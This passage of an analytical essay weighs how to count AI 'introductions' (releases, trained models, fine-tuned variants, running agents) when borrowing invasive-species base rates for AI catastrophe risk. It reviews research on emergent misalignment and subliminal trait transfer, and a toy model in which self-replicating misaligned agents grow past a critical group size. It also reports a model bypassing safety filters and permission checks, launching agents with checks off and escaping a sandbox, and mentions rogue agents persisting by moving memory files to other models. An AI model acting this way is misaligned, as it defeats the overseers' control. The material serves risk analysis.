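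The 0.58% is also not comparable with the tens rule's 1%. The tens rule gives the share of introduced species that become pests of any kind, while Freitas-Groff's figure is the added risk to one particular victim. On an island with 200 bird species, a predator that adds 0.58 percentage points to each species' extinction risk would be expected to eliminate about 1.2 of them. It would count as a pest, even though any one species would very probably survive it. The risk to a particular victim is the more relevant measure for human extinction, because humans are one species, but 0.58% is much too low as an estimate of the chance that an AI will do serious damage somewhere.

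The contrast between predators and herbivores supports counting by kind. If the harm depends on what sort of animal arrives, we learn little about stoats from ten more shipments of rabbits. Pooling an AI that can break into computer networks with one that only translates documents would be a similar mistake, and developers report such abilities for each release.

### His trouble with "events"

Freitas-Groff expected the total risk from an event to be higher than the risk over its first fifty years, since its effects can last longer. Some of his results show the reverse, which he called "far from ideal" and attributed partly to the difficulty of defining an "event". For instance, his average estimate of the chance that AI kills eight billion people is about 0.07% over fifty years, but only 0.0001% per AI invention. He thought these particular numbers were nearly worthless, because he had fitted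 statistical curves to a handful of deaths.

He had the same problem with existing AI. He wanted to know how often a "major AI system" has a critical incident, meaning one that kills or nearly kills many people, or seriously disrupts national or global interests. But he could not decide what should count as one system, so he tried counting companies, patents and journal articles instead. Of all AI companies founded since 1982, 0.034% had had a critical incident, compared with 11.1% of major AI companies.

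The larger figure is more than 300 times the smaller one. Judging from his results, the larger figure appears to come from one company out of nine, and the smaller from about five out of some 14,500. He also estimated the probability of at least one critical incident if history ran again with independent companies, which was 65.4% for the major companies and 99.3% for all companies. For threatening inventions, his fifty-year estimates, based on no past extinctions, are 5% per category of invention and 0.6% per single invention.

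His attempt is not a bad one, and he described it as a rough start that others should adjust, but it shows that treating AI as a species does not tell an analyst how many species there are. His rate applies to the arrival of superhuman AI. If two companies each launched a superhuman model in the same year, we would need to know whether that was one arrival or two. Counting two independent arrivals instead of one would raise the chance of extinction from 6.25% to 12.1%.

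### How many releases have there been?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks language models on an index that combines results from more than 50 tests. In an analysis announced in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026), it counted 17 models that had held the top position since GPT-4 lost it in February 2024. They held it for a median of about seven weeks. The index covered 168 models released since the start of 2023.

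An analyst could defend counting either the 17 record-setters or all 168 models as releases. If each release had the illustrative 1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harmful case would be about 16% with 17 releases and about 82% with 168.

The shorter list counts only record-setting models as new species, so it would leave out a slightly weaker model that a developer had trained carelessly, even if that model had worse tendencies than the leader. Leaving it out would make sense if the danger came only from new abilities, because a model weaker than one already on sale adds little that the world has not already survived. But misalignment depends on what a system aims at as well as what it can do.

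Many of the entries are also closely related models from the same developer. OpenAI's GPT-5 took the lead on 7 August 2025 with a score of 150.0 and held it for 61 days, until OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro, which scored 150.5. Epoch's margins of error for the two scores almost coincide, at 147.3 to 156.3 for GPT-5 and 147.4 to 157.3 for GPT-5 Pro. Epoch counts the two models separately because it treats any increase in score, however small, as a change of leader. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 also held the lead one after the other.

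By the argument from shared weights, GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5 are one species if Pro is just GPT-5 with more computing time for each answer. If OpenAI trained them separately, they are two species, though probably close relatives. The names and scores are not enough to tell which is true. OpenAI also released the smaller GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on the same day as GPT-5, so the full index has four scored models from this family, all released within two months.

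One could count model families instead, much as Freitas-Groff counted genera. Suppose, for illustration, that the 168 models belonged to 40 families and that all models in a family had the same outcome. The chance of at least one harmful case would fall from 82% to about 33%. Nobody knows how alike the models in a family are, and assuming that they all share one outcome is no safer than assuming that their outcomes are independent.

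Conversely, a single name sometimes covers several models. Epoch gives separate scores to the April, June and September 2025 versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a single score, although the index includes results for that model with several limits on how long it may reason. A single score is right if weights are what matter, because a longer time limit does not change them.

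Even the list of record-setting models can change, because Epoch re-estimates old scores when it adds new tests and models. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had set a new record with 161 points, ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro's 160. Epoch's later table lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3 and Fable 5 at 161.0, so by those scores Fable 5 never held the record.

The short leads also raise a difficulty about time. A species' base rate covers everything that happens after it arrives, sometimes over thousands of years. To deal with this, Freitas-Groff measured time in two ways. In calendar years, humans caused practically no extinctions in their first decade anywhere. If time is measured by the amount of thinking done, a superhuman AI might get through much of human history very quickly. On that basis, he assigned about a quarter of the megafauna risk to the first ten years and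 all of it to the first fifty.

A single release might be in wide use for only a year or two before its successor replaces it. Assigning each release the full lifetime risk of a species would overstate the total, unless harm tends to come early. But a developer's family of models can continue for decades, and a flaw in its training methods could pass from one release to the next. This is another reason the family might be a better counterpart to the species than the individual release is.

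### One model with two names

Sibling models are at least different products. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as two configurations with identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, which has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and Anthropic gives direct access only to people and organisations it has vetted.

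These are two releases if we count names but one if we count trained weights. For misalignment, one seems right, because goals that the model acquired in training would be present in both configurations, and Anthropic designed the extra safeguards mainly to stop people from misusing the model. But a filter that blocks requests for help with hacking might also hinder a model that tried to hack something on its own initiative, so the same goals could lead to harm in one configuration and not in the other.

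The earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June, was more complicated. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that they also shared an underlying model, but that Fable 5 handed certain risky requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. If a Fable 5 session had ended in harm, an investigator would have needed to find out which model had produced the harmful output before attributing the harm to a release.

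These cases are compatible with the argument from shared weights, but they show that product names are a poor guide to which systems share weights. An analyst who uses the argument has to find out which weights each product uses. For closed models, that usually means relying on what the developer discloses.

### Trouble before the launch

A more serious problem with counting releases is that a model can act before it is released. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5.1 internally before its launch, and the company's monitoring caught rare cases in which the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with permission checks switched off. During an outside partner's testing, it also exploited a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, to read files outside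 the sandbox.

Anthropic rated the sandbox incident low severity. It found the internal cases in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that the model had been trying to complete users' tasks and had no separate goal. These events were small, but they happened before the model's release, when a count of releases would have recorded zero introductions for it.

Suppose an analyst had calculated a rate at the end of August 2026. If she had counted the sandbox incident but only the models already on sale, her rate would have been too high, because the incident would have had no matching introduction. Leaving out both the incident and the model involved would have excluded the period when the developer knew least about how the model behaves.

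The fuller version of the tens rule can account for the period when only the developer uses a model, because it starts from imported species, before any have escaped. Such a model is a little like an imported animal in a cage, and on this view the introduction happens when it escapes, regardless of the launch date.

A commercial launch does not necessarily release a model in the way that opening a cage releases an animal. When a company sells access through its own servers, customers send requests and receive answers, but the weights stay where they were. Copies leave the developer's hands only when it publishes the weights. A launch does reliably change how many people use the model and how many tools and accounts they connect it to. That can matter a great deal, but some internal agents may already have wider access to important systems than a typical customer would give them.

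### Counting trained models instead

Someone who favours counting by model can accept all this and drop the word "release". The unit would be the trained model, and its introduction would be the first time anyone, inside the company or outside it, runs it with the ability to act on real systems. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would count as one introduction. Models that a developer uses internally but never sells would be included, and a model's later launch would not count as another introduction.

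European regulators have already moved in this direction. As PPC Land notes, the Commission's guidelines say a model's lifecycle begins at "the start of the large pre-training run", the first and longest stage of training. Obligations under the EU AI Act also begin then and continue through changes the provider makes after launch, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, adds that anything the original provider develops from that run remains the same model, including versions further trained for a special purpose. If GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro came from the same run, they would count as one model under this rule.

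I think this is the best version of the case, but it gives up part of its original argument. Copies of one release behave alike because their weights are identical. Versions from one pre-training run have different weights, and developers do the later training to change how the model behaves. Anthropic saves snapshots of a model at various points in training and tests several of them. It also makes a "helpful-only" version without the usual safeguards. It used an earlier helpful-only version for some of its biological tests, because a model that refuses to answer would have looked less capable than it was. A finding about the helpful-only version might not hold for the model on sale.

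An analyst therefore has to choose between counting every distinct set of weights, which would include many snapshots that hardly anyone runs, and counting each pre-training run, which would combine versions with different tendencies. The mixed models that ecologists use for related species could in principle avoid this choice by adjusting for both the run and the version. But they would need outcomes for many versions of many runs, and there are no catastrophic outcomes to use as data.

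Launches also have public dates, while outsiders do not generally learn when a company first used a model internally, or how many models it trained and then abandoned. Leaving unreported harmless models out of the count would inflate the rate, as unrecorded failed introductions do in ecology. The notification duty could give the European Commission a fuller list of the largest models than the public has, though it would not show when the harmless ones were first used.

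Finally, if a developer kept training one base model for years and sold the results under new names, the Commission would still treat them as one model. This sensibly keeps the same company responsible throughout, but each round of training could introduce a new fault, and counting only one model would miss it. The guidelines apply a different test when another company does the further training, even though the change in the model's behaviour might be the same.

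## The case for counting fine-tuned variants

Copies of a release share their faults because they share their weights, but fine-tuning changes the weights. When the bank trains Quill 2 on its contracts, the resulting variant may keep the original's tendencies, lose some of them or gain new ones. The developer tested Quill 2 before this training. If fine-tuning can change behaviour so much that nobody can predict a variant's risk from its parent's test results, then each variant is a new trial and belongs in the denominator.

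Some changes are deliberate, as when the hobbyist trained Quill 2 to stop refusing requests. The argument is stronger for changes that nobody wanted or thought to look for. Since 2025, researchers have produced many changes of this kind to study them.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers containing code with security holes. As they expected, the variant learned to write insecure code, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice that users should electrocute themselves. They called this *emergent misalignment*. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when it was insecure but the data presented it as educational.

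*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions, but only 6% of the time on 48 others. The team registered the 48 in advance and chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour, so 6% is the better estimate.

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained each open model for one pass through 5,400 examples of code. They compared each variant with a copy of the same model trained on secure code, to separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general. GPT-4o got worse by 23.1 percentage points on deception and by 13.4 points on their own alignment test. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became clearly more misaligned in both of two training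 runs with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the chance elements of training.

Three more models became significantly worse in one run but not in the other. The difference between runs may just be noise. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, fell behind its twin by 0.99 points on a ten-point scale in one run and by 2.06 in the other, and only the larger gap was statistically significant. If the difference is real, a variant's behaviour can't be predicted even from its parent and training data together.

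The versions that Schreiber and Goldstein saved during training provide better evidence. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the insecure-code task after eight of about 40 steps, but showed no detectable misalignment until later. If one developer stopped at step eight and another continued to the end, their variants would have the same parent, the same data and nearly the same skill, but only the fully trained one would be misaligned.

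Checking the training data is not a reliable way round this. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on examples of good behaviour and then tested them in settings where the same behaviour would be wrong. On questions about gender equality, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4%, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1%. The researchers had matched the tests to the training data, so the results show how large the effect can be but not how common it is.

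### How much a variant keeps from its parent

The experiments so far show that variants can differ from their parents. An analyst also needs to know whether some parents are more likely than others to produce bad variants, because the variants would then not be independent.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, which made 104 variants. They tested eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the subject of the training data. If *r* is the share of answers that show a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the share afterwards, their score is

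(*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

A model that deceives in 50% of its answers before training and 75% afterwards scores 0.5, because it has moved halfway to the worst possible result. A score of zero means no change.

The 13 variants of Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 over all the behaviours, while those of Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001. The other six parents fell between 0.079 and 0.306. All eight were trained the same way on the same data, so an analyst who knew only the parent could have made a useful guess about the variant.

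Some of that gap may come from the training method. The team used *LoRA* (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small added component called an adapter. In Qwen3.8-27B, the adapter changed the attention mechanism, which relates words to one another, in only 16 of 64 layers. A different method might have affected that model more. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes.

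Two other studies suggest that the parent model matters. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), variants trained on medical, finance and sports data gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time on questions outside those subjects, which is fairly close for such different material. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. It is therefore too strong to say that a variant's risk cannot be predicted from its parent.

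But nobody can read all of it, and a short test of the variant will not reveal what they miss. Domingues and colleagues also gave their variants a short test, the eight questions from the original study. Among pairs of variants with identical results on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. Variants trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 0.00 on the short test, although their score for discrimination had risen by 0.18.

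For 12 of the datasets, the team also trained control variants on the same prompts with harmless answers, and these barely changed. Most companies fine-tune on data that is more like the harmless answers than the harmful ones. If their variants stay as close to the parent model as the controls did, counting each one as a new trial would mostly add near-copies to the denominator.

Since the experiment trained every parent on every dataset, a statistician could fit a mixed model to the results, with parents in place of species and datasets in place of sites. Judging by the averages, the parent would account for a large share of the variation. But each combination was trained only once, so chance differences between runs are mixed in with the other sources of variation. It is also unclear which features of a parent matter. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible,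 but Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size.

### Millions of models on one website

Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, gives some idea of how large this denominator would be. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models there. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 2,942,466 in a newer snapshot. If each model had the illustrative 1% chance of causing harm, the newer count would imply more than 29,000 harmful cases.

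Most of these records are not known to be fine-tuned variants, though. Laufer and colleagues built family trees from the links that uploaders record between a model and its parent. IBM's Granite 3.1 has a tree of 147 models over five generations. Of Granite's 18 direct descendants, only five are fine-tuned, and the other 13 are quantised versions, which store the same weights less precisely to save memory. Across the whole site, they found 191,072 parent–child pairs linked by fine-tuning, about a tenth of the number of models.

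That figure undercounts variants because it leaves out adapters, which uploaders label separately. LoRA produces adapters, so the 104 variants in the experiment above would not have been counted. The figure also leaves out relationships that nobody recorded and private variants such as the bank's and the hospital group's. The true number could be well above 191,072, and no public record would establish it.

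Many of the models on the site also have little to do with the danger in question. The most downloaded model in the 2025 study was an image classifier that detects explicit pictures and cannot plan an escape. Erfan and colleagues found that only 97,940 models, or 3.3% of their total, had more than 100 downloads. A model that nobody runs can do no harm, so we could count only these 97,940. A 1% rate would still predict about 980 harmful cases, so either the borrowed rate is far too high for this unit or most of these models should not count as introductions.

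Laufer and colleagues also used the family trees to study inheritance, by comparing the labels attached to each model, such as its licence, languages and task. Models in the same family had more similar labels than models picked at random. But two fine-tuned siblings were more alike, on average, than a parent and its child. If each child had changed at random, the siblings would have differed more from each other than from the parent, because each would have moved away from it separately. The children must have tended to change in the same direction. For example, they often dropped support for other languages and kept English.

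If behaviour followed the same pattern, ten variants of one parent might all develop the same new fault, and a test of the parent would miss it. We can't tell from the study whether behaviour does, because the researchers compared the models' descriptions, not their answers. Some of the resemblance may come from shared software, since about 30% of the derived models have documentation that includes the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically".

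### Traits that pass between relatives

The most surprising evidence that variants of one parent are related comes from *subliminal learning*, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. They told a "teacher" model to love owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any reply that contained something other than numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. The student had never seen the instruction about owls, but it began to name the owl as its favourite animal. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud's team also found misalignment could pass between models through training data.

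*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises the original finding that traits passed through unrelated data as long as teacher and student shared a base model. Later results are mostly consistent with this. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers tried to pass a liking for cats, dogs or tigers between two unrelated models, OLMo and Qwen, in both directions. None of the six students named the animal more often by over 1.3 percentage points. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student with the same base as its teacher became better at counting letters after training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests. An unrelated student, Nemotron, reached 9.5% accuracy, compared with 9.3% for its control.

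The rule has exceptions. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reports weak transfer between different bases. Transfer between bases can also occur when the teacher writes ordinary prose instead of numbers, probably because faint signs of the preference remain in the text.

Researchers also disagree about the strength of the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues replied that the best learning rate depends on the size of the adapter. When they tuned the rate for each size, the effect was strongest with the smallest adapters. After training on the same 25,800 number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite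 animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. Training all the weights can also transmit the preference, but it takes far more data.

Suppose the hobbyist's variant of Quill 2 writes practice questions, and the hospital group uses them to train its own variant. The questions could pass on a bad tendency without any visible sign in the text. They would probably do less harm to a rival developer's model. The two variants would then fail together because one had influenced the other, which cannot happen in independent trials.

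However, these students all trained on a relative's output, so the experiments do not show that the bank's and the hospital group's variants, made separately from different data, will behave alike. The comparison of 104 variants is better evidence that they will. It supports treating variants of one parent as close relatives, whose outcomes are more alike than those of unrelated models. Even separately trained models can make the same mistakes, however.

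### One third of the original computing power

Someone who counts variants has to decide how much further training makes a new one. European regulators have set a threshold for legal purposes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The Commission expects this only in exceptional cases.

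The law firm Freshfields says the test is meant to identify significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and that the Commission assumes a modification above the threshold makes such a change. If the company cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others. The resulting duties mostly cover only the modification. But a company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model must meet all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

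Emergent misalignment needs far less computing than this. The researchers behind *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) report that each of their misaligned variants took between 20 and 75 minutes to train on a single high-end AI chip. If we generously assume that the chip performs 10^15 operations per second, 75 minutes comes to

75 × 60 × 10^15 = 4.5 × 10^18 operations

A general-purpose model has used more than 10^23 operations in training, so the Commission's threshold of a third of that total is at least 3.3 × 10^22 operations, more than 7,000 times what the longest of these runs used. A variant could therefore become broadly misaligned in an afternoon of fine-tuning and still count as the original model under the Commission's rule.

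The rule might still be useful for ranking variants if more computing reliably meant more change. Within a single run it sometimes does, since DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned only in the later steps. But a modification that is larger by another measure can change behavior less. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 model with adapters of increasing size. Larger adapters have more weights to train, yet the share of misaligned answers in coherent prose fell from 15.8% with the smallest to 3.1% with the largest. A company could also use a great deal of computing to teach a model Icelandic without changing how honest it is.

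The threshold is a poor way to count introductions, because almost every variant would count as part of its parent model. That doesn't make it a bad law, since a threshold low enough to cover every 75-minute training run would impose a provider's paperwork on many small firms, most of whose variants are harmless.

An alternative is to compare behaviour directly, by testing the original and the modified model on the same questions and comparing either their overall abilities or their individual answers. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study written for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. They treat computing power as a stand-in that takes less work to measure, but researchers would first have to check it against measured changes in behaviour. They set no threshold, and they think there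 is no objective point at which a modified model becomes a distinct one.

They also doubt that anyone will soon be able to guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour. This is probably the best reason for counting variants, because without such a guarantee, a developer who has tested Quill 2 thoroughly still cannot vouch for the bank's fine-tuned version.

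An analyst could therefore count a variant as a new introduction if its behaviour differs from its parent's more than a harmless control's does. She would have to count changes for the better as well as for the worse, or her rate would be too high. Her count would also depend on which test questions she asked, as the variants that passed the eight-question test show.

### Agents kept in text files

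Behaviour can also change without any training. Many agents get their character from a prompt with standing instructions and from memory files, which the model reads when it starts work. The bank could turn a cautious agent into a reckless one by editing a page of instructions, and anyone counting sets of weights would miss the change.

An experiment by Nief and colleagues shows how much a prompt can matter. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves, using a prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When they tested the student with the same prompt, 97.9% of its answers mentioned wolves. The figure was 13.0% with no prompt and 0.9% with a prompt that identified the model as Qwen. If the trait had been harmful, a tester who used only the Qwen prompt would have passed the variant as safe.

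The files can also move to a different model. If the marketing firm switches from Quill 2 to another developer's model, it can give the new model the old agent's instructions and memories, and the agent will carry on with the same customers and unfinished tasks. Some people who worry about self-copying agents think a rogue one might survive this way. If one company cut it off, it could continue on another company's model, or on open weights on a private computer.

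Counting variants would record that agent as a new introduction each time it changed models, and would group it with every unrelated agent that used the same weights. Counting sets of files would keep the agent as a single introduction when it changed models. But the files change whenever it saves a memory, so two agents that started from the same page of instructions could have different files within an hour.

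## The case for counting agent instances

Two running agents with the same weights and instructions soon differ because each has its own task and its own record of what has happened so far. An agent must also be running to do harm, since stored weights and instructions cannot send an email or delete a database by themselves. Any damage Quill 2 does at the marketing firm will come from an action by a particular instance, so each instance the firm starts is another chance for damage.

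The argument works best for rare behaviour. Suppose that one in 100,000 instances of the bank's variant does something seriously harmful because an unusual mix of documents and tools leads it to a bad plan. If the bank tests 1,000 instances before deployment, it has about a 1% chance of seeing this. Over the next 200 working days it runs a million instances and should expect about ten cases. The weights are the same throughout, so counting releases or variants would give a single introduction and could not explain why the harm appeared in deployment but not in the trial.

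### Thousands of agents at once

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to company figures in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* A monitor checked more than a billion of the agents' decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, which comes to over 21,000, or several hundred a day. A blocked decision isn't necessarily dangerous, but at this scale even very rare behaviour occurs daily.

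The 30,000 is the number of agents running at one moment, not the number of introductions. If each agent ran for a day before another replaced it, the platform would have run about 930,000 agents in August, or about 22 million if each ran for an hour.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents running at once reached a solution about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents had worked for about 50 hours on a related problem.

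The other units fit this case badly. The agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had not released, so a count of releases would be zero. OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version of the model in the middle of the work. Counting variants would add a new introduction at that point, although the same agents continued working on the same problems.

Rohit Krishnan, an investor and engineer quoted in Axios' *The bot population bomb*, thinks the world could reach a trillion agents "very quickly". At the illustrative rate of 1%, that would mean ten billion harmful cases.

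The count also depends on how a company divides its work. The bank could give 5,000 agents one file each or 50 agents a hundred files each. The second arrangement has a hundredth as many introductions, though the agents read the same files and could make much the same mistakes. Counting decisions or hours of running time would avoid this problem, much as road safety statistics often use miles driven, but an introduction would then no longer mean an arrival.

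### What Crawley and Tanaka count as one agent

The most careful attempt to define an agent for this purpose is in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which examines when a population of misaligned agents would die out and when it would grow. The paper defines a population as a set of active AI systems and a unit as one member of that set. A unit includes a model, its tools, a computing budget and a way of recording memory and activity.

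Copying weights to a new computer adds a unit to the population only if an additional system starts running there and can help add more systems. An agent that was already running counts as a new unit if it starts helping to do this. A controller and the subagents it directs count as one unit when they act as one system. Machines, processes and API calls (requests that software sends to a model over a network) do not count as units.

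The rule about subagents helps with the problem of divided work, because a company cannot increase its number of units just by having one agent delegate to others. The rule is less clear for the 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem. They exchanged messages and worked towards one result, so they might be 10,000 units or one very large unit. Crawley and Tanaka treat them as a group of about 10,000 agents, which seems reasonable if each could have carried on without the others.

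A stricter definition requires that each unit be able to help add more units. The bank's agents read customers' files, and nothing they do creates or recruits another agent, so by this definition they are not a population, however many there are. This definition suits a study of growth, but it leaves out an agent that does serious damage once and never copies itself.

### Growth when each agent works alone

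Crawley and Tanaka first suppose that every agent tries separately to add more agents, for example by obtaining computing power and starting another system on it. They divide time into intervals, each long enough for one attempt. In each interval:

- an agent's attempt succeeds with probability *q*;
- a successful attempt adds κ (kappa) agents on average;
- the population loses a fraction μ (mu) of its members, because their budgets run out or somebody shuts them down.

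A population of *N* agents therefore expects to gain κ*qN* agents and lose μ*N*. The expected change is

*N*(κ*q* − μ)

This is positive only if *q* is greater than μ/κ. The population's size doesn't affect whether it grows, because *N* multiplies both gains and losses.

Suppose κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, so *q* has to exceed 0.2. If *q* is 0.1, a population of 16 agents gains 0.8 and loses 1.6 per interval on average, and a population of 16,000 gains 800 and loses 1,600. Both shrink by 5% per interval, but the larger one takes longer to disappear.

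These are averages, and real populations also depend on luck. A single agent with *q* above the threshold might be shut down before its first success, so starting with more agents would raise the chance that at least one line of descendants survives, as the simple formula for released animals implies. Below the threshold, every line eventually dies out, so the chance of a lasting population is zero however many agents there are at the start.

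More agent instances always mean more chances for a single bad act, but having more independent agents makes establishment more likely only if each agent is already capable enough.

### Growth when the agents pool their work

Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that the agents make one joint attempt in each interval, sharing what they discover. If the attempt succeeds, every member can use the result, so the population gains κ*N* agents. Let *p*(*N*) be the probability of success for a group of *N*. The expected change is now

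*N*(κ*p*(*N*) − μ)

and the population grows when *p*(*N*) is greater than μ/κ. Since a bigger group has a better chance of success, size can now decide the outcome.

To work out how much better, they picture an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further step multiplies the number of paths by a factor *B*, and the work by about as much. They assume that each small increase in depth solves the same fraction of the cases that were still failing, at a rate ρ (rho). The chance of failure therefore shrinks exponentially as the search gets deeper, while the cost of going deeper rises exponentially. Putting the two together, the chance of failure falls as a power of the work done. If the work is proportional to the number of agents, then

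*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(*N* / N_ref)^−β

Here p_ref is the measured success probability of a reference group of N_ref agents. Crawley and Tanaka call the exponent β = ρ / ln *B* the collaboration gain. Doubling the group's size multiplies its chance of failure by 2^−β.

Setting *p*(*N*) equal to μ/κ gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref × ((1 − p_ref) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

A population below a critical size shrinks, and a larger one grows. Ecologists call this a *strong Allee effect*, after Warder Clyde Allee, who reported with E. S. Bowen in 1932 that goldfish exposed to colloidal silver survived longer in a group than alone. Their experiments showed only that company can help. In the strong form, it helps so much that a population below the critical size cannot last.

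In Crawley and Tanaka's main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that their joint attempts succeed 10% of the time. Growth requires a success rate of 20%, and β is 0.035, so doubling the group cuts its failure rate by only about 2.4%. The critical size is

16 × (0.9 / 0.8)^(1/0.035) ≈ 463

With the same κ of 0.5 and μ of 0.1 as before, the expected gains and losses at different sizes are as follows.

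| Agents in the group | Chance that the joint attempt succeeds | Expected gain | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 15.6% | 7.8 | 10 |
| 463 | 20.0% | 46.3 | 46.3 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | 111 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | 1,408 | 1,000 |

The laboratory would see its group of 16 agents shrink and might conclude that the model was safe in this respect. A group of 1,000 agents running the same model would grow, even though no individual agent was more capable.

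The important comparison for choosing a denominator is between one large group and many small ones. In this model, 29 separate groups of 16 agents all die out, while a single group of 464 barely grows. Both cases have 464 instances, so multiplying the number of instances by a fixed rate per instance would give the same risk for both.

### How far to trust the figure of 463

Crawley and Tanaka chose the values in this example to show how the threshold works. They call the theory a toy model and do not claim that any current population of agents is close to a critical size.

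The result is very sensitive to the chosen values. If growth required a success rate of 15% instead of 20%, the critical size would fall from 463 to about 82. If operators shut down 15% of the agents in each interval instead of 10%, growth would require a success rate of 30%, and the critical size would rise to about 21,000. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore raise the critical size by a factor of about 45, provided everything else in the model held.

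There is little evidence about β either. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to OpenAI's published results for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding working attacks on known software flaws. β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the model did. In the example, those values give critical sizes of about 1,780 and 88. Each fit rests on three data points, for one, four and 16 agents, and the agents' task did not include starting or recruiting others. Crawley and Tanaka call the exercise a consistency check and warn against extrapolating the curves.

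Other assumptions about teamwork change the critical size in the example. If agents partly duplicate one another's work, so that useful work grows as *N*^0.72, the critical size rises to about 1,714. If a shared bottleneck limits the total work, it might be about 550, but with a slightly lower β there would be no critical size and every population would decline. If agents in very large groups hinder one another, the population might grow only between about 761 and 2,610 agents.

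The assumption about how many agents each success adds matters even more. In the main model, a joint success lets every member add agents, so a group of 10,000 gains a thousand times as much from it as a group of ten. Suppose instead that each success made room for exactly 50 more agents, whatever the size of the group. The group of 16 in the example would then expect to gain five agents and lose 1.6, so it would grow. The group of 1,000 would expect to gain 11 and lose 100, so it would shrink. The population would settle at a little over 70 whether it started above or below that size, and there would be no Allee effect. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that κ would have to vary with population size if computing power or other resources became scarce. They also hold μ constant, although a large population may be easier to detect.

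The model shows that a test on a small group can be misleading, though it does not establish how many agents are too many. Groups in use are already much larger than the groups tested. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI's published results for groups of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16, while the company ran about 10,000 together on mathematics. They propose that developers increase group size gradually in controlled settings and measure how success changes. Developers would have to repeat this for each new generation of models, because the critical size falls as agents become more capable.

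### The Hugging Face incident

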